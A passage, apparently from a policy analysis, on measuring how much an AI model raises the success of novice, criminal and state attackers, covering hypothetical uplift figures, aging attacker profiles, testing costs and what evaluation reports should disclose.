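| Success with the model | 1% | 24% | 75% |
| Attempts per year | 10,000 | 500 | 40 |
| Harm per success | $20,000 | $2 million | $50 million |
| Extra harm expected per year | $2 million | $200 million | $100 million |

The last row shows the extra harm, which is the uplift multiplied by the number of attempts and the harm per success. Using the 80% as the uplift for all three groups would overstate the extra harm by a factor of 80 for novices, 4 for criminals and 16 for the state team.

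The same maximal score is compatible with a different conclusion for each level of attacker. The chatbot adds little to the risk from novices, so the developer has no strong reason to restrict it further. Criminals would succeed six times as often with a copy of the model, which is a good reason to withhold the parameters. The state team would gain only five percentage points. Withholding the model would prevent those extra successes but would not lower the 70% success rate the team already achieves, so better defences for its likely targets would probably help more.

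### Problems with attacker profiles

The novice column would be out of date as soon as the developer published the model's parameters, because novices could then download the model and a free scaffold too. If that raised their success rate to 10%, the extra harm from novices would increase tenfold, to $20 million. This can happen quickly; attackers adopted ARTEX within weeks of its release. Zhang's tiers of technical sophistication can go out of date in the same way, because they describe what attackers can build themselves, and a free tool can give a beginner much the same result.

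Each profile therefore needs a date and a list of events that would trigger a new test, such as the release of a better scaffold. Zhang argues that profiles are most urgent for open-weight developers, who can't recall a released model. But a profile of today's attackers is also least adequate for these developers, because later attackers with better tools could still use the model.

Attackers also pool their skills. Suppose an attack has two steps, and one criminal succeeds at the first 90% of the time and at the second 10%, while another has the opposite strengths. Alone, each completes 9% of attacks, but if each takes the step they are good at, they complete 81%. Criminals can also buy a skill they lack, and one of SaferAI's nine scenarios covers people who break into networks to sell the access. A novice who buys from them starts inside the network, so an evaluator who assumes that every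 novice starts outside will underestimate what some novices can do.

Evaluators, especially those who work for the developer, may choose attacker profiles that make the model look safe. In the example, a developer could publish only the novice's 1%, which would be accurate but badly misleading. Zhang proposes that developers publish their profiles in advance, that outside auditors check whether the tests match them, and that a public registry record the results, much as economists register trials. This would stop developers from choosing a profile after seeing the results. But a developer can often guess beforehand which attacker will do badly, so an outside body should choose at least one of the profiles.

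The cost of testing depends heavily on the size of the uplift. Detecting the criminals' improvement from 4% to 24% would take about 50 attempts with the model and 50 without it, by the formula used earlier for laboratory trials. The novices' one-point gain would take roughly 850 attempts in each group, and the state team's five-point gain about 1,400. At $50,000 an attempt, the state team's attempts with the model would cost about $70 million, not counting the attempts without it. Evaluators could therefore measure a large uplift for criminals but would have to rely on expert judgement for states.

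### What the maximum adds, and what to report

Running the maximal-affordance test first can save much of this expense, because the evaluator needs the attacker profiles only if that test fails to rule out the danger. In that case, the profiles help show who could already use the ability and which restriction would affect them.

The maximal test also helps evaluators anticipate attackers nobody has profiled and what known attackers might do later. In the example, the criminals succeed in 24% of attempts, compared with 80% in the maximal test. The 56-percentage-point difference roughly measures how much better tools, more money, expert help and an easier starting position could add, but not when criminals will get them.

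Readers can use either kind of result only if they know the test conditions. Zhang wants companies to explain in each system card how their tests dealt with all six attributes. That would be an improvement, but the attributes describe only the attacker. A report also has to specify the model version, the safeguards, the hints, the number of attempts, how the evaluator counted successes and the target's defences. An evaluator needs further evidence to claim more than that the model did at least this well.

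| What the evaluator claims | What the report has to include |
|---|---|
| Floor: the model did at least this well | The full test conditions, every attempt including failures, and a check for cheating |
| Maximum: no relevant attacker would do better | All of the above, plus which attackers and what period the claim covers, how the evaluators compare with those attackers, whether more computing or different tools still raised the score, and the safety margin |
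| Estimate: this attacker would do about this well | The full test conditions, plus evidence that such attackers have these resources, results without the model, the margin of error, and the events that would make the profile out of date |
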